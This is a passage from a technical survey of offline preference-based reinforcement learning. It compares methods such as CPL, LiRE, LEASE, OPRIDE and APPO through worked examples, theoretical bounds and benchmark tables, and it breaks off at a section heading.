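Labels based on regret also show whether to take the gamble described earlier, which pays a prize or −10 with equal odds. If the prize is 11, gambling is the right decision, so a person who judges by regret prefers both the winning and the losing fragment to the safe one. If the prize is 9, the person prefers the safe fragment to both. The two prizes therefore produce different labels even when people never make a mistake. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited error-free labels based on regret always determine which policies are optimal, which is not true of those based on total reward.

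To test whether regret or total reward better describes real choices, researchers recruited people online to compare fragments of a delivery van's route across a grid. The van received a reward of 50 for reaching its destination, a penalty of 50 for hitting a sheep and a penalty for each step. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the total-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the observed choice a probability of 0.57, and the total-reward model 0.54. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people also tended to choose the fragment that ended in a better position.

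The regret model's advantage is real but small, and the setting may have favoured it. Participants had practised the task and knew the rewards as dollar amounts, so they could tell good decisions from bad ones. Both models led to near-optimal policies with several hundred labels or more, but the regret model did so more often with fewer labels.

The two models also give identical probabilities when actions have predictable results and both fragments run from the same starting state to the end of the task. The choice of model therefore matters most for short fragments.

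### Contrastive Preference Learning

Regret is awkward to use with a reward network, because computing it requires the optimal values for a reward that keeps changing during training. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid this by working in a version of reinforcement learning that gives the policy a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping its actions varied. In that version, the best policy π\* satisfies

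−regret of a step = α ln π\*(a | s)

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) applies the preference loss directly to the policy, so it needs neither a reward network nor a value network. An action with a low probability under the best policy has high regret. CPL therefore scores a fragment as α times the discounted sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to its actions.

Suppose α is 1, there is no discounting, and the policy gives the two actions in fragment A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in fragment B 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 0.67. Training raises the probabilities of the actions in the chosen fragment relative to those in the other. Direct preference optimization, a common method for language models, is the special case in which the two fragments are answers to the same prompt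 and their probabilities are measured relative to those of a reference model.

Since probabilities sum to 1, the labels no longer leave a constant undetermined, but they don't determine the probability of unseen actions. Hejna and colleagues describe a state with three actions in which people compared only the first two, and each won half the time. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit these labels as well as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 do, so the policy could put most of its weight on an action that nobody has judged. To prevent this, CPL multiplies the score of the losing fragment by λ, which is below 1. With λ at 0.5, the average loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second.

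The main CPL experiments used six Meta-World tasks and scripted labels based on regret. With 10,000 comparisons and the robot's state as input, CPL beat a two-step method using IQL on five of the six tasks. With camera images as input, the two methods performed about equally. CPL did better again when the labels ranked all 2,500 fragments in a smaller set, which amounts to about three million pairs. It trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the two-step method.

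These labels follow the preference model that CPL assumes. A two-step method would assume that they reflect total reward, so its reward network would learn something close to negative regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this situation. The mistake does not necessarily make the policy worse. Hejna and colleagues prove that, in their setting, using exact negative regret as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

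On four hopping and walking datasets with 100 or 500 human labels each, CPL averaged 84.8, compared with 80.1 for a plain reward network and 88.1 for the transformer reward of Kim and colleagues. Of the three methods, CPL scored highest on Hopper medium-expert, at 109.1, and lowest on Walker2d medium-replay, at 48.3. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker2d medium-replay labels did not follow regret because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

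### Searching for a preferred behaviour

Kang and colleagues took a different route with OPPO. One network compresses each recorded trajectory into a vector z, and a second network learns to reproduce the trajectory's actions from the states and z. The labels then guide the search for a target vector z\* that lies close to the preferred trajectories and far from the rejected ones:

loss = max(distance to preferred − distance to rejected + margin, 0)

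After training, the policy runs with z\* as its input. OPPO averaged 79.7 over nine hopping, walking and running datasets with scripted labels, compared with 75.9 for a Decision Transformer using a learned reward and 79.4 for one using the true reward. The labels contributed, because the same network averaged only 64.7 when it received the vector of the best recorded trajectory instead of z\*, and 49.9 when it received the vector of the worst. However, these tests used up to 50,000 labels. With 500 labels, the average over the three Hopper datasets fell from 94.4 to 83.6.

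*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* introduced DPPO, which first fits a model that predicts which of two whole fragments a person would choose, and uses its predictions to label more pairs. DPPO then trains the policy to raise a score that is high when the policy agrees with the preferred fragments. Hejna and colleagues borrowed this way of labeling pairs for their tests with human labels. Both methods avoid a reward for each step but still depend on a learned model of the person's choices.

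### Preference-based Value Optimization

The proof for CPL assumes unlimited labels, and the theorem for IPL does not specify how many are needed. *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* (Kang and Oh, 2026) combines a value-fitting method, PVO, with a guarantee for limited data. The learner receives labelled pairs of trajectories and a separate set of unlabelled ones.

In ordinary value learning, the temporal-difference loss penalises departures from the Bellman equation. Computing this loss requires a reward for every step, but comparisons of whole trajectories determine those rewards only indirectly. PVO replaces the temporal-difference loss with a *value alignment loss*, which fits the value function to be consistent with the preference feedback. This loss also works in actor–critic algorithms, which train a separate policy network alongside the value function.

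Kang and Oh prove that the amount of data PVO needs to reach a suboptimality of ε grows as 1/ε², the best possible rate. FREEHAND already had the same dependence on ε but was too hard to compute. PVO is practical to run and adds no settings for preference learning.

Kang and Oh report that, on continuous control benchmarks, PVO consistently beat strong baselines, including methods with no guarantee, and its results varied little between runs. Replacing the temporal-difference loss with the value alignment loss substantially improved learning from preferences. This comparison is better evidence about the new loss than the overall ranking is, because the competing methods differ from PVO in many other ways.

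### Learning the environment before the task

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first use unlabelled recordings to learn what each action leads to, then use preference labels only to determine which task to perform. The recordings contain much more information about how a robot moves than a few hundred labels do.

FB-PbRL first learns the *successor measure*, the discounted number of times the robot will visit each state after taking an action, which does not depend on any reward. Once a reward is known, the action's value is the sum over all states of discounted visits times reward. For example, if an action leads to 3 discounted visits to the goal and 7 to other states, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the action's value is 3.

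The network stores the successor measure as a product of two vectors, F for the action and B for the visited state. F and the policy also take a task vector z, usually a few hundred numbers long. Pretraining covers many random choices of z, so the network already contains policies for many tasks. To find the z that a person wants, the method averages B over the steps of each fragment, giving a vector b, and fits

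P(the person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(z·b_B − z·b_A))

With B fixed, this loss is convex in z, so the search for z cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A second stage adjusts F, B and the policy around the chosen z.

In effect, the method fits a small reward model on features learned from unlabelled recordings, although Yang, Hsu and colleagues describe it as learning without a reward model. They derive the formula from a reward that is linear in B, and z·B gives a number to every state.

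The experiments used recordings of undirected exploration instead of the standard hopping and walking datasets, where a policy can do well with a wrong reward. The table gives average returns over four tasks in each domain, with 2,000 scripted labels. The ensemble is the two-step method of Shin and colleagues, which could choose its own queries.

| Domain | DPPO | OPPO | Two-step ensemble | FB-PbRL with a separate reward model | FB-PbRL |
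|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 202 | 251 | 276 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 242 | 248 | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 309 | 569 | 631 | 714 | 847 |
| Point mass | 16 | 24 | 338 | – | 571 |

DPPO and OPPO did worse than the two-step ensemble in every domain, so removing the reward model was no advantage in itself. When Yang, Hsu and colleagues put an ordinary reward model back into their own method, FB-PbRL (fifth column), scores fell but stayed well above the ensemble's. On Cheetah and Walker, this version kept about two thirds of FB-PbRL's lead over the ensemble, so most of FB-PbRL's success there came from pretraining.

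On Quadruped, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the score by only about 10%. But pretraining cannot supply behaviour that the recordings lack. When a point-mass goal lay in a corner rarely reached in the recordings, FB-PbRL scored 6 and the ensemble scored 53.

With human labels, the advantage over two-step learning was less clear. On a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL scored 71.2, and LiRE, a two-step method that learns from ranked lists, scored 70.0. DPPO scored only 50.4 on that task, but it outscored FB-PbRL, 76.3 to 70.2, on one of two datasets in which a robot hand turns a pen.

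### Working without a reward to examine

A reward model is also useful for finding mistakes. Luu and colleagues could plot predicted rewards along a failed attempt at the banana task and see which steps the model overrated. IPL allows a similar plot, but its implied rewards keep changing during training and include any errors in the value estimates. CPL scores each action relative to the alternatives in the same state, which does not show whether the state itself is desirable. OPPO's target vector does not score individual steps.

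Ensembles also take more compute. A two-step method can average several small reward networks and then train one policy on the result. Without a reward network, each member of the ensemble has to be a value function or a whole policy. Averaging the actions of two good policies can also produce a bad policy. For example, if one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, the averaged policy runs into it.

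Lacking a reusable reward model matters most when there are few preference labels, because a fitted reward model can assign rewards to any number of unlabelled recordings. A different algorithm can also use those rewards later. The basic CPL loss uses only the fragments that people compared. IPL and FB-PbRL also learn from unlabelled recordings, though without a separate reward model, so they are better suited to problems with few labels.

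Methods without a separate reward model also need different controls to test whether the labels matter. They have no predicted reward to replace with a constant or multiply by −1, but reversing every label has much the same effect as negating the reward, and randomizing the labels removes their information. These controls would be especially useful on the standard hopping and walking datasets. On Hopper medium-replay, IPL scored 73.6 and CPL 72.4, while the best of the algorithms that Li and colleagues trained with zero reward reached 65.7.

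## 2024 to 2026: Good policies from fewer labels

With ten labels per task, the older methods in the Meta-World tests often did worse than setting every reward to zero. Removing the reward model does not solve this problem, because doing so adds no information about what the person wants. Between 2024 and 2026, several teams looked for ways to learn more from each label. LiRE infers extra comparisons from a ranking, and LEASE uses the reward model to label extra pairs. Sim-OPRL and OPRIDE instead choose questions whose answers help identify the best policy.

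### Comparisons implied by a ranking

If a person prefers C to B and B to A, they presumably also prefer C to A. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) used this assumption in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* to build ranked lists instead of unrelated pairs. Their method, LiRE, finds each new fragment's position by binary search.

Suppose a list already ranks seven fragments from A (worst) to G (best), and the program adds a new one, X. The person compares X first with D, in the middle, and prefers X, then with F and prefers F, and finally with E and prefers X. The new order is A, B, C, D, E, X, F, G. These three labels give seven comparisons involving X, because the ranking implies the other four (X is preferred to A, B and C, and G is preferred to X). Building the whole list of eight this way takes at most 17 labels and gives 28 pairs.

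Longer lists give more pairs per label, because M fragments give M(M − 1)/2 pairs but need only about M log M labels. In the experiments, 100 labels per list ranked about 47 fragments, giving about 11 pairs per label. Much of this efficiency came from ties. A fragment that ties with one already in the list joins its group and needs no further comparisons, and each list had only about nine groups. Without ties, 100 labels would rank only about 26 fragments in the worst case, or 3.3 pairs per label.

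If B is preferred to A and C to B, the implied preference for C over A contains no new judgement, and any reward model that orders the first two pairs correctly also orders the third correctly. The extra pair changes the distance between their rewards. If all three fragments start with equal rewards, C is preferred in both of its pairs, B in one of its two, and A in neither, so the first training step raises C's reward, lowers A's and leaves B's unchanged. With independent pairs, the reward of every preferred fragment gets the same initial increase, whether the fragment was slightly or far better.

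One wrong answer can also put several wrong pairs in the list. If the person had wrongly preferred D to X in the first comparison and answered correctly after that, X would have landed between C and D, and the list would contain two wrong pairs. Ties can cause errors too, because two fragments that tie with a third may not tie with each other. In the main experiments, a script generated the labels and marked two fragments as tied whenever their total rewards differed by less than 12.5. Fragments with total rewards of 100 and 120 can both tie with one at 110, and the list then records them as equal, although a direct comparison would separate them.

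Choi and colleagues also changed the formula for a choice. In place of the Bradley–Terry model's exponentials, they used the plain share

P(the person prefers A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

with rewards kept positive. To fit the same choices, the sums now have to be the exponentials of the old ones. Three fragments with sums of 1, 2 and 3 under the standard model would have sums of about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so the gap between the best two becomes much larger than the gap between the worst two.

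They tested both changes on eight Meta-World tasks, using recordings from robots partway through training. A policy trained with the true reward succeeded 86% of the time on average and one trained with zero reward 10%, so the reward clearly matters on these data. The table gives average success rates with 500 scripted labels:

| Labels | Standard formula, 300 training epochs | Standard formula, 5,000 epochs | Linear formula, 300 epochs |
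|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 40.4% | 56.7% | 53.7% |
| Ranked lists | 45.9% | 74.6% | 74.8% |

With the standard formula and short training, ranking added only 5.5 points. With either longer training or the linear formula, it added about 20, so the lists help only when the reward model has been trained far enough to benefit from them. The paper's headline comparison, where 200 labels in lists beat 1,000 independent labels by 66% to 44%, overstates the effect of ranking alone because it uses the linear formula for the lists and the standard formula for the independent labels.

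Flipping up to 30% of the labels hurt LiRE less than it hurt independent pairs with the linear formula. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% of labels flipped beat independent pairs with none flipped. The only test with human labels was small, with one author giving 200 labels for each method on a button-pressing task. Policies succeeded 91% of the time with lists and 43% with independent pairs, both using the linear formula.

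A list also has to be built one answer at a time, because each question depends on the previous answer. Several people could each build their own list, but dividing the work on a single list is harder than dividing a set of unrelated pairs.

### Letting the reward model label new pairs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, added pairs that no person had seen to the reward model's training data. They trained networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, then ran the current policy inside this learned model to generate new trajectories. They used the reward model to label which trajectory in each pair was better, and trained it on these labels alongside the original ones.

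A reward model fitted to 100 labels makes many mistakes, so LEASE keeps a generated pair only if three reward networks are confident about it and agree. For walking tasks, their average probability for the preferred fragment must exceed 0.85, and the standard deviation of their predictions must be below 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the policy algorithm. Predictions of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.87 pass under either limit. Predictions of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 average 0.88, but their standard deviation is 0.13, so LEASE discards the pair.

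The 100 labels per task came from the sets of 2,000 that Yuan and colleagues had published. They were human for the hopping, walking and running robots and scripted for a simulated robot hand. Scores are scaled so that an expert gets 100:

| Tasks and policy algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels and generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, walking and running, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
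| Hopping, walking and running, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

About two thirds of the gain in the first row came from one walking dataset, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18 over three runs, so the apparent twentyfold saving in labels may not be reliable. In the second row, the generated pairs recovered hardly any of the score lost by using fewer labels. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, IQL scored 91.0 with 2,000 labels, 59.1 with 100 and 60.2 with LEASE.

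The filter modestly raised the accuracy of the machine labels on the robot-hand tasks, from 85.4% to 87.4%. Without it, generated pairs could do harm, as when the HalfCheetah score just mentioned fell to 54.5, lower than with no generated pairs. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that includes the share of wrong machine labels as a separate term. Generating more pairs shrinks the part of the bound due to small samples but not this term.

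The filter also cannot catch an error that all three networks share, such as the overrated shadow in the earlier example. The networks will be confident and agree, so LEASE will add pairs whose labels repeat the mistake.

LEASE did almost as well with 20 labels as with 100, averaging 63.6 versus 64.4 on the walking tasks with CQL. Liu and colleagues attribute this to simple rewards, which a few labels can capture. The learned reward may also have mattered little, because Li and colleagues had trained good policies on similar datasets with no useful reward. The main comparisons include no constant-reward control to distinguish these explanations.

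### Asking about simulated behaviour

A learned model of the environment can also generate more informative trajectories for a person to compare. Comparing two recordings is nearly useless when they are alike in the respect that matters. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy problem in which every recorded trajectory passes through a state with a negative reward. That penalty largely cancels when a person compares two recordings, so the labels reveal little about it. A simulated trajectory can avoid the bad state, and a single comparison between it and a trajectory that visits the state reveals the penalty.

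Their method, Sim-OPRL, trains five models of the environment and five reward models on different samples of the data. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each reward model, train the policy that would be best if that model were right, inside the learned environment.
2. Run each policy several times in the learned environment.
3. Show the person the two trajectories, from different policies, on which the reward models' predicted choices differ most, and refit the reward models to the answer.

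The first step is optimistic about rewards, since it trains a policy to maximize each plausible one. It also penalizes these policies wherever the five environment models disagree, which makes it pessimistic about the environment. Without that penalty, the program would ask about behaviour that might be impossible. The final policy is penalized for disagreement about rewards as well as about the environment.

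Pace and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale of 100. All labels were scripted, and the figures are averages over six runs:

| Task | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, disagreement | Simulated pairs | Pairs from new real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
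| HalfCheetah random | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Simulation helped most in the toy problem, which suits it, and in the sepsis simulator. In the sepsis simulator, a policy chooses antibiotics, ventilation and blood-pressure drugs, and the only rewards come when the patient survives or dies. On the other three tasks, choosing recorded pairs by disagreement already gave 64% to 76% of the total saving.

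The accompanying theorem divides suboptimality into two parts:

suboptimality ≤ ε_T + 2κ √(c ln(M/δ) / N)

Here ε_T is the error due to imperfect knowledge of the environment, N is the number of labels, and κ, M and δ have the same meanings as in the guarantee for FREEHAND. For comparisons of recordings, the second part also contains a coverage factor, which can be very large. This factor is absent for simulated comparisons, because they are designed to include the behaviour of policies that might be best.

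More labels do not reduce ε_T, and a poor environment model makes labels less effective. If the allowed suboptimality is ε, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)². Reaching a suboptimality of 0.2 takes four times as many labels when ε_T is 0.1 as when it is 0. The experiments on the toy problem also needed fewer labels as the number of recordings grew.

Human labels would be harder to collect than the scripted ones, because a script can apply the true reward to any list of states, while a person has to watch a simulated robot or read an invented patient's chart and judge it. Pace and colleagues see an advantage in medicine, where doctors could comment on synthetic patients without access to real records, but they did not test whether people can judge such trajectories reliably.

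### Questions that could change the policy

OPRIDE, by Yang and colleagues, follows the same principle using only recorded fragments, so it needs no model of the environment. It is based on the observation that asking about the options on which reward models disagree most can waste questions. Suppose a robot can take four actions. The first two end the attempt, with unknown rewards between −1 and 1. The other two have a known reward of 0 and lead to states worth far more. Reward models will disagree most about the first two actions, so the standard rule selects them for the person to compare. The answer cannot change the best policy, which takes neither action.

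OPRIDE therefore measures disagreement in value instead of reward. It fits two reward models to resampled labels, trains a value function for each with IQL, and looks for the pair of fragments that maximises

conflict = |[V₁(A) − V₁(B)] − [V₂(A) − V₂(B)]|

where V₁(A) is the value of fragment A under the first value function. In IQL, the value of a state is roughly that of the better actions recorded there. Uncertain rewards for bad actions therefore hardly affect it, and the useless comparison above scores low.

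Suppose V₁ gives 8 to fragment A, 4 to B and 9 to C, while V₂ gives 3, 7 and 8. The conflict is 8 for A and B, and 4 for each of the other pairs. The program requests a preference between A and B, which V₁ and V₂ rank in opposite orders, so the answer will contradict one of them. Adding a constant to every value in V₁ would not change the conflicts, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

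The rule can select a pair of fragments that both value functions rank in the same order. If V₁ gives two fragments 20 and 10 and V₂ gives them 11 and 10, the conflict is 9, higher than for A and B. The person's answer would probably agree with both value functions and so do little to separate them. Such pairs can result from differences in scale between the two functions, which can also distort the average of an ensemble's rewards.

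### A shorter horizon where values are uncertain

After the last question, OPRIDE averages the two reward models, assigns a predicted reward to every recorded step and trains the final policy with IQL. During this training, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps in each batch whose value estimates vary most.

If a step has a predicted reward of 1 and leads to a state with a value of 50, its value is normally 1 + 0.99 × 50, or 50.5. With the lower discount, it is 36. An overestimated future value therefore adds less to the value of earlier steps, which limits how far a reward error can spread.

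Lowering the discount factor is cautious only when values are positive. If the next state were worth −50, the lower factor would raise the step's value from −48.5 to −34. Comparisons of equal-length fragments do not determine whether rewards are positive, so the effect depends on the range chosen for the reward model's outputs. The share of steps given the lower factor is also fixed at 30%, so some steps get it even when the value functions agree almost everywhere.

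The results depend on these settings. On a tap-closing task, a lower discount of 0.7 scored 73.1, compared with 58.2 for 0.6 and 61.4 for 0.8. The published values of 0.7 and 30% were the best of those tried on each of the four tasks in the sensitivity tests. If Yang and colleagues chose them by true score, part of OPRIDE's lead comes from information that someone with ten labels would not have.

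### Separating error in the recordings from error in the labels

For a theoretical version of OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues prove a bound with two terms:

suboptimality ≤ c₁ √(C ln(N·Q·Π) / (N(1 − γ)²)) + c₂ √(κ d ln(K·R) / (K(1 − γ)))

The first term concerns the recordings. N is the size of the dataset, C measures how well it covers the best policy, and Q and Π are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies. The second term concerns the labels. K is the number of labels, R is the number of candidate functions for the difference between two returns, and κ is again the inverse slope of the logistic curve. The *eluder dimension* d is the length of the longest series of questions in which no answer can be predicted from the earlier ones. For linear rewards, d is close to the number of features.

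Suppose the first term, for recordings, is 0.3 and the second, for labels, is 0.4. Collecting a hundred times as many labels would cut the second term to about 0.04, ignoring the logarithm, but the bound would stay above 0.3 without more recordings. When the discount factor γ is 0.99, the factor under the root that depends on γ is 100 for labels and 10,000 for recordings. Longer tasks therefore increase the number of recordings needed far more than the number of labels, though recordings are usually cheaper.

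Yang and colleagues say the bound agrees with their finding that about ten labels are enough. But κ grows exponentially with the largest possible gap in return, so the bound is far too loose to predict success with ten labels. The bound does support the weaker claim that a large set of recordings can reduce the need for labels.

The paper also analyses a different algorithm from the one it tests. The analysed algorithm first narrows the policies down to those that could still be best, then runs two of them to produce new trajectories for the person to compare. A second theorem covers questions drawn from the recordings alone and adds a third term to the bound, which shrinks only with more recordings. This theorem requires coverage of individual states, which is hard to reconcile with the proof by Zhan and colleagues that step-level coverage can be insufficient for comparing trajectories.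 The paper omits the proof of the extra term, so the first theorem's two-term bound is the safer result.

### Results with ten labels

The main experiments gave every method ten comparisons of 50-step fragments per task. The Meta-World labels were evidently scripted, since the paper contrasts them with a later test on people. *Information-directed reward learning*, a method from 2021, also tries to ask questions that bear on the best policy, but uses a costlier statistical approximation to find them. The second column of scores below averages the results for all 24 Meta-World tasks in the appendix, and the last covers six AntMaze datasets:

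| Method | Ten main Meta-World tasks | All 24 tasks | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reward models, disagreement queries | 30.4 | 32.9 | 27.1 |
| Transformer reward | 31.4 | 35.6 | 50.4 |
| Information-directed queries | 57.0 | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 61.3 | 56.8 |

The paper reports an average of 65.3 for OPRIDE on the main tasks, but its ten scores average 67.3. The disagreement baseline may also have had too few labels. The stated total is ten queries, but the appendix describes only four: one random query at the start and one in each of three rounds.

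Both methods that ask about the policy did far better on Meta-World than the one that asks about the reward. But the methods differ in other ways, including the type of reward network. An ablation on seven tasks is more informative, because its last three rows share the lowered discount and differ in how the program chose the queries:

| Queries | Lowered discount | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer baseline | no | 45.8 |
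| Random | yes | 58.1 |
| Reward disagreement | yes | 56.8 |
| Value differences | yes | 83.5 |

About two thirds of the gain from using value-based queries instead of random ones came from two tasks. Scores rose from 13.8 to 79.0 on peg insertion and from 28.7 to 78.5 on sweeping. On the other five tasks, value-based queries averaged 85.4 and random queries averaged 72.8.

Two further ablations add less evidence than they seem to. One compares value differences with "reward difference", but its figures repeat the disagreement results above. The other compares lowering the discount with penalising the reward, but its penalty figures match those of an earlier test with random queries, so the comparison changes the queries as well as the form of caution.

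Ten labels were not always enough. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50.3 with ten labels to 75.9 with 20 and 79.1 with 30, then changed little with up to 100 labels. On a disassembly task, the score reached only 38.3 with 100 labels.

Yang and colleagues also compared OPRIDE with LiRE, which averaged 60.5 on the ten main tasks, about twice the transformer's score. Ranking can explain little of this gap, because ten labels are enough to rank only five or six fragments. Those give 10 to 15 pairs, hardly more than the other methods had. The linear formula or other details of training probably mattered more.

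The test with people used five Atari games, with screen images as input. Fifteen recruited players each made 50 comparisons per game, on pairs OPRIDE selected. OPRIDE scored 257 in Breakout, against 126 for the disagreement method and 154 for information-directed queries, and it also led in the other four games. This is encouraging evidence that the method can learn from human choices, but the test used up to 750 comparisons per game, so it doesn't show whether ten would be enough.

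### Where reward disagreement still helps

Choosing queries by disagreement between reward models had only modest support before these studies. Shin and colleagues found an advantage on four of five tasks, but much of it shrank under a more robust average. OPRIDE's ablation showed no advantage, and the LiRE experiments by Choi and colleagues also suggest none. Across their eight tasks, disagreement queries averaged 42.5% with 500 labels and 43.0% with 1,000, compared with 40.4% and 43.8% for random queries. Adding disagreement queries to LiRE helped on two tasks and hurt on a third, possibly because this repeatedly selected similar fragments that were hard to tell apart.

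The main evidence on the other side comes from Pace and colleagues. With 30 labels on the HalfCheetah random dataset, disagreement queries led to a score of 47 and randomly chosen queries to 17. Simulated comparisons added only two more points.

These findings are consistent if disagreement locates gaps in what the reward models have learned, but only some of those gaps affect the policy. In HalfCheetah, reward comes mainly from moving forward, so almost any uncertain fragment is useful to label. The Meta-World recordings for OPRIDE were mostly random behaviour, and reward models can disagree about many such fragments without affecting the choice of a good policy. This would also explain why Shin and colleagues sometimes got a more accurate reward model and a worse policy from the same queries.

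OPRIDE's ablation is not conclusive evidence against the older rule, because the ensemble had only two members, which shared all but their last layer. Their errors were probably highly correlated and their disagreement a poor signal. The value-based rule did much better with the same two members, so an ensemble is still useful for choosing questions, provided the program works out what its disagreement implies for the policy.

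A person has to wait while that calculation runs. In the user study by Shin and colleagues, retraining the reward models alone was too slow. OPRIDE also trains value functions, for 10,000 steps at the first question and 100,000 at the tenth.

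## 2025 to 2026: How much of the behaviour the data must cover

After 2023, theorists believed that learning from comparisons of whole trajectories requires trajectory coverage, whereas state-action coverage is enough when every recorded step has a reward. They based this on a lower bound by Zhan and colleagues, whose proof uses an example small enough to check by hand.

### Two recordings that hide the better action

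Suppose a task has two steps and one state, with a choice between actions a and b at each step. Half of the recordings are "ab" and half are "ba". The true reward is either 1 for every a and 0 for every b, or the reverse.

Both recorded trajectories have a return of 1 under either reward function, so under the Bradley–Terry model a person chooses each with probability 1/2. Even a million labels could not distinguish the two functions. Numerical scores for whole trajectories would not help either, because every score would be 1.

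The best policy earns 2, by playing "aa" under the first reward function or "bb" under the second. A policy that plays "a" x times on average earns x under the first function and 2 − x under the second, so it loses 2 − x under the first and x under the second. These losses add up to 2. The learner cannot use the labels to tell the two functions apart, so its expected loss is at least 1 under one of them, however many labels it has. Zhan and colleagues use a more general inequality for this last step and get a lower bound of 1/2.

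The recordings have good state-action coverage. C_st is 2 because the target policy takes its preferred action at every step, and that action appears at each step in half the recordings. C_tr is infinite because neither "aa" nor "bb" occurs. If each step came with its own reward, a single recording would show which action earns 1, and an offline algorithm could join the first step of "ab" to the second step of "ba".

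For longer tasks, the proof adds earlier steps with zero reward. For coverage ratios C between 1 and 2, it makes this situation arise in only a fraction C − 1 of attempts, which multiplies the unavoidable loss by C − 1.

### APPO: a game in place of the confidence set

In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) kept the assumption of trajectory coverage, which they call essential. FREEHAND searches a confidence set for the worst reward function, which is intractable for neural networks, so they replaced the set with a game between the policy and an adversary.

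Their method, APPO, first fits a reward model r̂ to the labels in the usual way. For the current policy π, the adversary then picks the reward function r that minimises

[J(π; r) − J(recordings; r)] + λ × D(r, r̂)

The part in brackets is the policy's advantage over the recorded behaviour. D is the average absolute difference between the return gaps that r and r̂ predict for pairs of recorded trajectories. The adversary therefore looks for an r that makes the policy's advantage small while keeping D small. Training alternates between choosing r and improving the policy a little against it.

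This produces pessimism about rare behaviour. Suppose λ is 5 and the policy always produces a kind of trajectory that makes up 1% of the recordings. If the adversary lowers the return of that kind by 1, the policy's advantage falls by 0.99. Only about 2% of recorded pairs contain exactly one such trajectory, so the penalty is 5 × 0.02, or 0.1, and the adversary gains from the change. If the same kind made up half the recordings, the advantage would fall by 0.5 but the penalty would be 2.5. In general, the adversary lowers the return of behaviour whose share of the recordings is below 1/(2λ), which is 10% in this example.

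An offline learner cannot run the policy to measure its advantage. APPO instead estimates the advantage using the link between values and rewards that Inverse Preference Learning also uses. The adversary adjusts a value function, which implies a reward function. The advantage is then the difference in value between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, averaged over recorded states and summed over the steps. To update the policy, APPO multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

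Kang and Oh proved that

suboptimality ≤ c × C_tr × κ × √(H ln(M/δ) / N) + two further terms

where H is the horizon, and κ, M, δ and N have the same meanings as in the guarantee for FREEHAND. The further terms shrink with more unlabelled recordings and more rounds of the game. Halving the allowed suboptimality takes four times as many labels but 16 times as many unlabelled recordings, whereas FREEHAND would need only four times as many of both. This is the price of an algorithm that can run.

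Kang and Oh describe their label requirement as matching FREEHAND's, but this depends on the measure of coverage. FREEHAND's requirement grows with C_r², which is at most C_tr, while the bound above grows with C_tr². In the 20-step task with random recordings, C_tr is about a million, so the two requirements differ by a factor of about a million. Kang and Oh note that their analysis also works with a finer measure like C_r.

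They tested APPO on the eight Meta-World datasets of Choi and colleagues, on which policies fail when trained with constant or random rewards. The table gives average success rates with 500 scripted labels:

| Method | Two button-pressing tasks | Other six tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL with the true reward | 72.3% | 90.7% | 86.1% |
| IQL with a plain reward network | 5.2% | 63.9% | 49.2% |
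| IQL with a transformer reward | 11.9% | 50.6% | 40.9% |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 21.8% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| DPPO | 2.4% | 19.4% | 15.2% |
| APPO | 58.9% | 52.3% | 53.9% |

APPO's lead comes entirely from the two button-pressing tasks. The plain reward network did better on the other six, most clearly on a sweeping task where it succeeded 87% of the time and APPO 27%. Both methods use the same kind of reward model, so the differences come mainly from how they train the policy. With 1,000 labels, APPO averaged 56.1% and the plain network 50.8%. Choi and colleagues had reached about 75% on these tasks with 500 labels by using ranked lists. APPO accepts any reward model, so it could use such lists too.

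These results show that an algorithm with a guarantee can compete with methods that lack one. They do not show whether trajectory coverage is necessary, because nobody measured or varied the coverage of the recordings.

### Errors that cannot keep cancelling

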